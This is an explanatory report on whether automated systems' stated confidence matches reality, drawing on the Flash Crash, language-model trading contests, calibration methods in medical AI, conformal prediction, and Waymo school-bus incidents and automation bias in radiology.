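That account comes from *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff at the CFTC and SEC, the American futures and securities regulators. MarketWatch published an edited summary of it, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Worries about European debt had already pushed shares down that day, and buyers were scarce. A fund company then decided to protect its investments by selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures tied to the S&P 500 share index. Its algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how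 quickly the sale finished.

| New York time | Events in the E-Mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The algorithm starts selling contracts worth about $4.1 billion in total |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within moments, start reselling what they have bought, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
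| 2:45:28 | The exchange automatically pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |
| About 2:51 | The algorithm finishes its sale |

The fund company had sold as many contracts once before, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that took price and time into account as well as volume. That sale took more than five hours, while this one took about 20 minutes because the algorithm sold faster as volume rose.

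Volume was a poor guide to how many people wanted to buy. Suppose an algorithm set to sell 9% of volume sells one contract, and traders resell it ten times within a minute. Those trades add 11 contracts to the volume, so the algorithm sells another 0.99 of a contract. At that rate of reselling, its own sales would create almost enough volume to keep it selling at the same pace, even if nobody bought the contracts to hold. The real market was more complicated, but the staff report also warns that high volume is not a reliable sign of willing buyers, especially when prices are moving fast.

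The algorithm produced no probabilities, so any overconfidence has to be inferred from its design, which treated heavy trading as proof that the market could absorb more. Unlike Knight's fault, this one came with useful warning signs. By 2:45:28, buyers' standing orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. An algorithm that slowed down when those orders disappeared, or that had a simple minimum price, would have sold less as prices fell.

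The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many trading firms' systems had paused automatically when prices fell sharply, so that people could check for bad data or unknown news. This was reasonable for each firm, but so many paused at once that some shares had almost no buyers or sellers left. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges and the industry's own regulator cancelled them that evening. The exchange's five-second pause worked better because it stopped everyone together and let buyers return before trading restarted.

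### Who caused the Flash Crash?

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where the E-Mini trades, disputed the emphasis on one seller. It pointed out that the fund company made less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes and sold more than half its contracts while the price was rising. CME Group had an interest in defending its market and its customer, but the second point fits the official figures, which show that the algorithm sold about 35,000 of the 75,000 contracts before the low point.

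The 5% figure is less convincing because high-frequency traders inflated total volume by passing contracts back and forth. According to the staff report, between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who meant to hold their positions sold about 30,000 more contracts than similar investors bought. The algorithm alone sold 35,000, more than that difference. Other sellers together sold even more, so the algorithm was not the only cause, but its sales were large enough to matter.

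High-frequency traders are the other main suspected cause of the crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used records of every E-Mini trade and found that these traders behaved during the crash much as they had on the previous three days. Together with slower market makers, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. Their support for the official account is not fully independent, because the regulators' report drew on an early version of the same research, and three of the four researchers had been CFTC employees or contractors while the fourth had worked under a CFTC contract.

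Menkveld and Yueshen, in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, look instead at the link between the futures and share markets. Some traders normally buy futures when they become cheap compared with the underlying shares, and sell the shares at the same time. If these traders stop, a seller of futures can rely only on buyers in the futures market. Menkveld and Yueshen describe their evidence that this link broke down as suggestive. American prosecutors later accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with large orders he intended to cancel. Researchers disagree about whether those orders could have had much effect. Yueshen writes in an article for INSEAD Knowledge that the cause is still not understood.

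These explanations can all be partly right. Each depends on programs reacting to one another within seconds, and none requires a wrong price forecast.

### Language models with real money

A trading agent built on a language model may take seconds or minutes to read the data and choose a trade, much longer than a high-frequency program takes. But if no person approves its orders, a bad decision can still lose money before anyone reads the reasoning behind it.

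The best-known live test is Alpha Arena, run by the American company Nof1. In October 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade six cryptocurrencies, with leverage and without human help. The contest lasted about 17 days and ended on 3 November.

| Model | Return |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% |
| Grok 4 | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% |
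| GPT-5 | −63% |

The six accounts together lost about 28% of their money, while someone who held bitcoin would have roughly broken even. All six models have newer successors, so the ranking is weak evidence about current models.

The models also had to state their confidence in each trade, from 0 to 1. In a technical post during the contest, Nof1 reported that Qwen3 Max usually gave the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest. Qwen3 Max also took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's. Nof1 thought that confidence had little to do with how well the models traded, although Qwen3 Max went on to win and GPT-5 came last.

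With six models and one short period, that final order could easily be due to chance. A better test would compare each model's high-confidence trades with its own low-confidence ones. It would also need to define what the confidence refers to, such as the chance that the trade makes a profit. A few dozen trades per model would still be too few to measure calibration well.

The horse-racing test described earlier used simulated bets, but it gives stronger evidence because the models overestimated their chances of winning the bets that Kelly's formula selected. A trading agent that bets more when its confidence is higher would be exposed to the same error.

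### What a short contest cannot show

Suppose six traders with no skill each run an account with an annual volatility of 100%, which is plausible for cryptocurrency bought with borrowed money. Over 17 days, luck alone would give each account's return a standard deviation of about 22%. If their results were independent, the best of the six would gain about 27% on average before fees. Qwen3 Max's 22% gain is therefore not evidence of skill by itself. The other models' heavy losses are harder to explain by luck, partly because frequent trading increases fees.

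Longer tests have had less dramatic results. *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gave models a simulated $100,000 to trade 20 large American shares from March to June 2025. The best model returned 2.5% and GPT-5 returned 0.3%, while buying and holding the shares returned 0.4%. Even the best model's 2.1-point lead over buying and holding could be chance. If luck alone typically caused a difference of 5 percentage points a year, a difference of about 3 points either way would be normal over four months.

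*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested earlier language-model strategies on two decades of prices for more than 100 shares. The advantages their designers had reported over short periods and a few shares mostly disappeared. The strategies were too cautious when markets rose and took too much risk when they fell. An overconfident trader would also take too much risk in a falling market, but the study measured returns, not stated confidence. The models may have seen some of the outcomes during training, but that would usually improve their results, so it makes the poor results more believable.

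Live trading avoids this problem but takes a very long time to show whether a model is any good. If a model truly beat the market by 5 percentage points a year, and luck moved its yearly result by 10 points, it would take about 16 years for its advantage to reach two standard errors, the usual minimum for taking a result seriously. But developers replace their models within months. Short contests also rarely include a market crash, and a $10,000 account is too small for its orders to push prices against it, the way Knight's did.

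A short contest can reveal gross failures, such as an agent that misreads its own position or accidentally bets nearly everything. Testing for these failures takes less than 16 years and, judging by Knight's record, seems worthwhile.

### When many traders rely on the same model

One trading agent with a small account can hurt only its owner, but regulators worry more about many firms using similar models and selling at the same time. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that wider use of AI could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike in a crisis. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks and regulators from the largest economies, had listed the same danger in November 2024. Neither was describing an event that had already happened.

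The International Monetary Fund reported in October 2024 that exchange-traded funds run with AI replaced their holdings about once a month, whereas other actively managed share funds took more than a year. Some of the AI funds traded even more during the market turmoil of March 2020. That could add to a rush of selling, although funds that trade quickly do not necessarily trade in the same direction. The clearest case of similar models selling together is still the episode of August 2007, which involved older statistical methods.

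An experiment by two economists at the US Federal Reserve gives some reason for optimism. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) had language models play a trading game from earlier research on how people follow the crowd. The models relied more on their private information than people did, and copied other traders less. They did follow the crowd when the researchers told them to maximise profit and following was the best choice.

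But traders can make the same mistake without copying anyone. The game gave each player separate private information, while real firms may send the same news to the same model and get the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models were both wrong on one set of test questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The test did not involve trading decisions, so the result supports the regulators' warning only indirectly.

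A regulator would need to know which model was behind each order to observe correlated AI trading directly. Firms in the European Union already have to report a code for the algorithm that made a trading decision, but two firms can report different codes for programs that use the same language model.

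## Which methods make a stated confidence match the facts?

Sepsis scoring systems, image readers, chatbots and value-at-risk models produce figures that people can compare with outcomes and adjust, whereas Knight's order router had no probabilities to correct. The adjustment can be as simple as dividing by one number. Other methods replace a single answer with a range, or pass doubtful cases to a person. Nearly all of these methods rely on past cases, so they work best when new cases resemble the old ones.

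### Dividing the scores by a temperature

Temperature scaling corrects a classifier after training. The developer takes labelled cases that the model has not seen and divides every raw score by a number T before softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + e^{z_2/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

The developer picks the value of T that gives the lowest log loss on those cases and uses it from then on. With raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, the top answer has a probability of 94% at T = 1 and 74% at T = 2. Changing T doesn't change the order of the answers.

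Suppose a model with two possible answers always gives its choice a score of 4 and the other answer 0, which amounts to 98% confidence. If it is right on 88% of the held-out cases, the best temperature T is 2, which lowers its stated confidence to 88%.

The method often works well on familiar data. *DUET-Net* describes a brain-scan classifier tested on three data sets. The best values of T were between 1.28 and 1.48, and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell by about two thirds on each set, for example from 7.2 to 2.3 percentage points.

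A single divisor works well only if the model needs the same correction everywhere. If a model is overconfident about melanomas and underconfident about harmless moles, the divisor is a compromise that suits neither. The correction can also fail when the images come from a different source. In *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten (2026) fitted T for three models that detect diabetic eye disease, using photographs of the retina from an Indian eye hospital. The ECE was 1.4 to 2.2 points on other images from that hospital and, with T unchanged, 8.6 to 14.9 points on images from France.

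Refitting T at the new site can fix this. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports that refitting on a sample of the shifted images cut the ECE from 17.2 to 3.6 points. Isotonic regression, a more flexible correction that maps scores to observed frequencies while keeping their order, cut it to 1.7. Both methods need labelled cases from the new site. Temperature scaling left the area under the curve (AUC) at 0.723, so the model was no better at telling diseased from healthy tissue. Before the correction, the model missed 58% of the diseased cases, and dividing the scores by T cannot correct any of those misses while the decision threshold stays at 50%.

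Fitting the temperature T can make calibration worse. In *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification*, a 94%-accurate network was underconfident and needed a T below 1. Minimising the log loss instead gave a T of 1.37, which raised the expected calibration error from 24.7 to 32.7 percentage points. This may be because log loss penalises a few very confident mistakes so heavily that they outweigh many cautious correct answers. Developers should therefore check calibration on cases that were not used to fit T.

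### Reading doubt from disagreement

To build an ensemble, a developer trains the same design several times from different random starting points, then averages the models' probabilities. Disagreement between the models is a sign that the training data did not determine the answer.

Suppose five models assess two skin lesions. For one lesion, all five give a 60% chance of cancer. For the other, three models give 95% and two give 7.5%, which also averages 60%. The average hides the difference, but this formula separates it out:

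$$\text{disagreement} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\bigl(H(p_1) + H(p_2) + \dots + H(p_M)\bigr)$$

Here M is the number of models, $\bar{p}$ is their average probability, and H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The total uncertainty is 0.67 for both lesions. Disagreement between the models accounts for none of it in the first lesion and about two thirds in the second, where more training data might help.

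*Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) compared five ways of estimating uncertainty on skin images pooled from 18 sources. In classifying lesions as malignant or not, a single network had an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) of 3.5 points, compared with 1.3 for an ensemble of five networks. Dropout, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off, takes less computation than the ensemble and was as accurate, but its ECE was 4.3 points, so using more computation than a single network does not guarantee better calibration.

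The share of uncertainty that came from disagreement also varied widely between methods. On the same images, it was 16% for the ensemble, 39% for dropout and almost zero for another method. A hospital should be wary of treating any one of these figures as a measure of what the model does not know.

Ensembles understate uncertainty when all the models make the same mistake. Koole and colleagues found that uncertainty rose with the number of methods that got an image wrong, but fell on images that nearly all of them got wrong. They also noticed that the harmless lesions with the lowest uncertainty almost all carried a clinician's measuring mark. The networks seem to have learned that marked lesions are harmless, although clinicians mark lesions that look worth measuring. Five networks trained on those images will probably all learn the same shortcut and agree.

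Ensembles do not protect against distribution shift either. Tao and colleagues cite research in which both ensembles and dropout became significantly worse calibrated on shifted data. The gain can be small even on ordinary data. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026), adding a dropout estimate to the model's own confidence raised the AUC for detecting its errors from 0.74 to 0.77.

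### Training a model to state its confidence

A chatbot's stated confidence is text, so developers usually have to change it by prompting or training. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained two small models that answer questions about medical images. They collected ten answers to each question and used the share that were right as the target for the model's stated confidence, so seven right answers gave a target of 70%.

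They repeated this with a black square in place of the image, and with different wrong options. They wanted confidence to fall when the model lost evidence it needed. Another part of the training pulled confidence towards 50% unless there was good reason to move it, and a third discouraged changes to the answers themselves.

The table gives results for MedGemma-4B, trained on questions from OmniMedVQA. The AUC is the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one.

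| Test set | Accuracy after training | ECE before and after | AUC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 80.5% | 14.6 → 18.4 points | 0.63 → 0.93 |
| PMC-VQA | 46.3% | 44.5 → 9.7 points | 0.53 → 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.4% | 65.6 → 18.4 points | 0.49 → 0.51 |

On the familiar questions, the ECE got slightly worse, but the confidence became much more useful for finding errors. On MedXpertQA, the hardest set, the model learned to state lower confidence, which greatly reduced its ECE, but its confidence still did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. None of the other methods in the comparison achieved this either. A doctor using the model would know to distrust its answers in general, but not which ones to check.

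### Ranges with a guarantee

Conformal prediction uses past errors to turn a forecast into a range, or a diagnosis into a short list. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Train the model on one part of the data and set aside n other cases for calibration.
2. Calculate an error score for each calibration case, such as the distance between the forecast and the true value.
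3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the cut-off, where k is (n + 1) times the desired coverage, rounded up.
4. For each new case, report every value whose error score would be no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose a company has 99 past house sales for calibration and wants 90% coverage. The cut-off is the 90th smallest error, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that error is $38,000, an estimate of $400,000 becomes a range of $362,000 to $438,000.

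If the new sale is like the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the model is poor or its errors don't follow a bell curve, though a poor model will have wide ranges. The technical assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their probabilities.

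The 90% is an average over both new cases and possible calibration sets. With a particular set of 99 calibration cases, the true coverage will typically be between 87% and 93%. Coverage can also vary widely between groups. If nine patients in ten have a common condition and get 95% coverage, patients with a rare one could get only 45% and the average would still be 90%. A developer can set a separate cut-off for each group, but needs at least nine calibration cases per group for 90% coverage and 99 for 99%.

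The guarantee also fails when someone selects the cases afterwards. Price ranges that are correct for 90% of the houses Zillow valued could be correct for far fewer of the houses it bought, because owners were more likely to accept offers that were too high.

For a diagnosis, the error score can be 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. With a cut-off of 0.85, the list for a new patient contains every condition the model gives a probability of at least 15%. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) proposes using these lists to sort brain scans. A scan with one condition on its list would go through automatically, and a scan with several or none would go to a specialist.

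The coverage guarantee applies to all scans together, so the error rate can be higher among those handled automatically. Suppose 600 of 1,000 scans get a single-item list and are handled automatically, and overall coverage is 90%. About 100 lists will be wrong, and if all of them are single-item lists, one in six automatic results will be wrong. The hospital would have to measure the error rate in that group directly.

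### When the world keeps changing

Prices in a crisis are not exchangeable with prices from a calm year, so a cut-off from the calm year will be too small. In 2021 Gibbs and Candès proposed an adaptive version that changes its setting after every result:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$$

Here α is the target miss rate, $\alpha_t$ is the miss rate used to set today's range, and γ is the step size. The last term is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 otherwise.

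With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.02, each hit raises the setting by 0.2 points, which narrows the range slightly, while each miss lowers it by 1.8 points and widens the range. Five misses in a row take the setting from 10% to 1%. A sixth takes it below zero and makes the range unlimited, which amounts to no forecast at all.

In the long run, the share of misses approaches the target whatever the series does. With these settings, the miss rate is guaranteed to be within 18 percentage points of the target after 250 trading days and within about 5 after 1,000. The method usually does better than this guarantee. When Gibbs and Candès tried it on the daily volatility of several shares, the miss rate stayed near its target through large market swings, while with a fixed setting, it drifted well away.

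A bank could use the same rule for its value at risk (VaR), which would help when exceptions come in clusters. But the range widens only after a loss, so the rule would have given no warning on the day the Swiss central bank let the franc rise. Like the supervisors' backtests, the rule also doesn't account for the size of losses.

### A test in vehicle control

In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) used conformal prediction to check the confidence of vehicles that steer from camera images. They tested a simulated racing car, a simulated cart balancing a pole, and a small physical car on a two-lane track. A predictor used recent images to estimate the probability that the vehicle would be within safe limits a set number of frames later.

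The researchers first corrected the probabilities with methods such as isotonic regression. For one network predicting 60 frames ahead in the racing simulation, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 7.2 points to 0.8. The error remained higher on the physical car. At 90 frames ahead, it fell from 28.0 points to 7.5 for the same kind of network, but only from 33.4 to 20.8 for another design.

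Mao and colleagues then grouped the predictions by stated probability and used past errors to set a limit on the remaining gap in each group. They aimed for the limit to hold 95% of the time, and it held 96% to 99% across the three vehicles. In the racing simulation the average limit was 9.2 points, so a stated 90% chance of staying on the track meant roughly 81% to 99% for a group of predictions, though not for a particular bend. That range is much too coarse for the braking decision described earlier, where the threshold was about 0.1%.

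One part of the system judged whether an image showed a safe position. It misjudged 0.4% of unsafe positions as safe on normal racing images, but 52.8% on unfamiliar, distorted images that the system had generated as forecasts. Adjusting the network to each new image, without any labels, cut that rate to 7.1%. The adjustment makes the network's answers more confident and more consistent across altered copies of the image. The test on distorted images counted errors but did not measure calibration, so the added confidence may not be justified.

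Mao and colleagues also cite earlier work that uses the adaptive method to plan paths around other moving objects. A planner can measure how far off its past forecasts of pedestrians' positions were and stay at least that far away. If Uber had done this for objects labelled "other", it might have found that many of them did not stay still as predicted.

Covering a whole path requires wider margins than covering a single position. If a forecast has 20 time steps with 90% coverage at each, the chance that at least one is wrong can be far higher than 10%. Setting coverage at each step to 99.5% guarantees at least 90% for the whole path, but this requires at least 199 calibration cases, and the wider margins may leave the car no room to move on a busy street.

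### Passing doubtful cases to a person

A deferral rule lets the system decide cases where its confidence is high enough and sends the rest to a reviewer. If a review costs £20 and an uncaught error costs £1,000, a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 2%, assuming the reviewer would catch it. Researchers call this way of setting the threshold Chow's rule.

Chow's rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that outcomes given a 2% probability must occur about 2% of the time. A hospital that reviews a fixed share of cases, such as the most doubtful 20%, only needs the system to rank cases well by how doubtful they are. Reviewers will still spend some of their time on correct results, so *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) argues that tests with a fixed review budget must report both the errors caught and the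 risk left in the accepted results.

Several medical studies show how many cases a hospital would have to review to catch a given share of errors. Koole and colleagues used an ensemble's uncertainty to rank skin lesions. *SCOUT* (2026) flagged microscope slides where software might have missed the tissue. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) combined three programs that outline the hippocampus, a brain region. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) tested an AI agent that diagnoses patients from their records.

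| Task | Handed over | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 20% | 73% (calculated from the error rates) |
| Tissue slides, looser setting | 31% | 62% of failed groups of slides |
| Hippocampus outlines | up to 35% | 92% |
| Diagnosis by an agent | 51% | 94% |
| Tissue slides, stricter setting | 71% | 95% of failed groups of slides |

Reviewing a random tenth of cases would catch about a tenth of the errors, and every method here did better than random review. But finding the last errors takes much more reviewing. On the tissue slides, raising the share of errors caught from 62% to 95% more than doubled the number of slides to review. In the diagnosis test, the reviewer would have seen about three right answers for every wrong one, and four confident errors would still have escaped review.

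The agent's confidence fell, as it should, when the researchers replaced the decisive test results in the records with normal ones, and it kept only 4% of cases instead of about half. However, it was wrong on about 16% of the cases it kept, up from 1.5%, so the threshold no longer corresponded to the same error rate.

The guarantee for the tissue slides is also easy to misread, because it limits unflagged failures as a share of all groups, not of unflagged groups. The looser setting aimed to keep that share below 10%. Among the groups it did not flag, 10.4% had failed, compared with about 19% of all groups, so someone who stopped checking unflagged slides would still be accepting more than half the original failure rate.

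Good calibration doesn't ensure that deferring low-confidence cases will catch many errors. *From Classification to Clinical Trust* describes a brain-tumour classifier with an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 1.65 points. It made 19 errors on 450 scans, 15 of them with more than 90% confidence. Deferring every answer below 90% would have sent just 15 scans for review and caught only four errors. The model was so accurate that most of its errors were bound to be among its many confident answers.

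How a system uses its uncertainty estimates can matter more than how it produces them. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), reviewing 10% of the image under a simple threshold on dropout estimates removed 14.7% of the errors. With the same estimates, a rule that concentrated on the riskiest pixels removed 38.6%. Also switching to a different uncertainty estimate raised this only to 43.2%.

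Deferral can also make a system look better by removing a whole group of patients from its results. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* reports that deferring 30% of scans cut complete failures from 28.8% to 7.2%. Most of the deferred scans showed small tumours, so the system had become reliable mainly for large ones. In 22 of the deferred scans, the software had marked no tumour at all, and a simple check for empty results would have caught these without a confidence score.

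The most encouraging result comes from a Dutch-led breast screening study in which AI read mammograms alone when its uncertainty was low, and radiologists read the rest. According to The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading*, this cut the radiologists' workload by 38%, while recall and cancer detection rates matched those of the usual reading by two radiologists. In RSNA's *AI Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, lead author Sarah Verboom notes that AI alone would have made the decision for 19% of the women recalled. Because most women prefer at least one radiologist to look at their images, she suggests that radiologists could also review those recalls.

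### Inputs unlike anything in training

Hein and colleagues found that a classifier can be confident about an image that belongs to none of its classes. The tutorial *UQMIA* (2026) describes out-of-distribution detection as checking whether an input belongs to the training distribution. A typical detector uses features the network has learned to measure how far a new image is from the training images. The developer might set the alarm at a distance that only 5% of familiar images exceed.

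A confidence threshold can't be relied on to catch a model's errors. *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions* describes an emergency-department tool that can identify only three conditions, so it would give one of those labels to a patient with contact dermatitis or a deep vein thrombosis. The external test included no such patients, so it is unknown whether low confidence would have flagged them. Even among patients who had one of the three conditions, the tool made four errors, and one had a stated probability of 1.00, which no threshold would have caught.

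Detectors built to flag unfamiliar inputs can also miss them. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on photographs of objects such as cats and trucks to estimate how probable a new image was. The models assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to the photographs they were trained on, so a detector that relied on those estimates would not have flagged the house numbers as unfamiliar.

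Detectors also miss changes that leave the input looking normal. The franc's movements looked normal until the central bank removed its cap. Questions to a chatbot can pose a similar problem. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) points out that most tests of uncertainty methods use well-formed questions with the correct answer among the options, while real clinical questions may be poorly formed or leave out the correct answer.

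False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. Suppose one image in 1,000 is truly unfamiliar, and a detector flags 90% of the unfamiliar images and 5% of the familiar ones. Out of 100,000 images, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. The model might also have got many of the unfamiliar images right.

### How many clean trials does it take?

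Checking that a failure is rare takes a large number of trials. If each trial has a failure probability of p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a system with no failures in 300 trials could still have a failure rate of 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million.

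Medical tests are usually far smaller. In *A Calibrated Deep Learning Framework Integrating Spatial Annotations and Clinical Metadata*, Ocak and Çatak (2026) describe their bone-tumour classifier's errors as clinically safe because it called only one of 342 malignant tumours normal. That is a rate of 0.29%, but the upper limit of their 95% interval is 1.62%, or about one tumour in 62.

Driving requires even more data. At the American rate of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, a company would need about 230 million miles without a death to show that its cars were no worse than average. Those miles would have to resemble the ones customers drive, and strictly speaking the count restarts whenever a software update changes how the car behaves. Simulation can supply more trials, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulation is.

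Probabilities near a braking threshold of 0.1% are almost as hard to check. Collecting the suggested minimum of 200 events for a precise calibration curve would take about 200,000 situations at that level of risk. Conformal prediction has the same problem, because a range with 99.9999% coverage needs at least 999,999 calibration cases. With fewer, the method can guarantee that coverage only by making the range unlimited, because the cut-off would have to be larger than any error in the calibration cases.

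## Does telling people that the machine is unsure prevent failures?

Passing a doubtful case to a person prevents a failure only if the person gets it right. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The car sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

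This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car was coming towards the bus in clear daylight and was the first vehicle to stop. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the agent replied. There was no crash. The report does not explain the agent's answer or describe what the agent could see.

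Unlike Uber's test car in Tempe, this one reported its uncertainty and stayed stopped while it waited for an answer. The weak points were the agent's answer and the car's response to it. Suppose the car had put the chance of active signals at 90%, and agents answered such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "no", the chance would still be about 32%. Even if agents were right 99% of the time, it would be about 8%, far too high to justify driving on to save a minute. A car that treated the reply as one more piece of evidence would have stayed where it was or asked a second agent.

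Telling people that the machine is unsure helps only if they can resolve the uncertainty. To do so, they must see the situation well enough, have enough time and make few enough errors.

### A recall that did not end the violations

A month before this incident, Waymo had recalled the software in 3,067 cars for a different fault. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again because the software determined that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The fault appeared after a release on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The filing contains no probabilities, but the software evidently gave more weight to a guess about another vehicle's intentions than to the bus's flashing red lights.

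Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. The filing does not mention remote assistance, so the fix may have done nothing about wrong answers from agents.

The violations continued. By late January the Austin school district had documented 23 and Atlanta's schools nine, Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. The Austin district had asked Waymo to stop driving around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused, according to Shepardson (2026) in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*.

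On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. The agency said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

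Waymo also maintains that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers do, as CBS News reported in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Phil Koopman, who researches the safety of automated vehicles, roughly estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the cars' record is perhaps ten times worse. Neither Waymo nor Koopman gives a count of violations per bus encountered, which the comparison requires.

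### Radiologists who follow wrong advice

One incident can't show how often people mishandle a machine's output. The best experiments on this come from radiology, where researchers can give many doctors the same images. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

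| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Automation bias affected every group, though experience gave some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions that these figures do not carry over directly to practice, since the AI was simulated. The table also compares radiologists' scores after right and wrong suggestions. Radiologists working alone would probably have scored in between, so the harm compared with having no AI is smaller than the table suggests.

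*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* is a smaller study in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

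Dratsch has proposed showing the probability of each output as one safeguard, according to RSNA, the radiological society that published the mammography study. A pilot study published in July 2026 used a commercial tool that already displays numbers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers assessed 60 cases without the tool, then again with it six weeks later. The tool marked each suspicious area that scored at least 10 out of 100.

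The median reader's detection rate for cancers that the tool missed fell from 71% to 39%, probably because those cancers had no mark and therefore no number. Readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark to mean that there was no cancer.

The scores may have helped readers dismiss false alarms. Among healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with the scores, up from 21% without them. In one such case, the three marks had scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, and the number of readers who wanted to recall the woman fell from six to two. But readers could also have improved because they were seeing the same cases a second time. The mix of cases was also unusually likely to mislead readers who trusted the tool, which missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test set.

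A lower cut-off would have marked some of the missed cancers, but it would also have added marks elsewhere. Readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more. The eye-tracking results are less useful because readers' fixations were only 0.02 seconds shorter with the AI, and the reports differ on where this happened. AuntMinnie links the shorter fixations to missed cancers, whereas *Automation bias in action* (2026), apparently an abstract of the same study, links them to false alarms.

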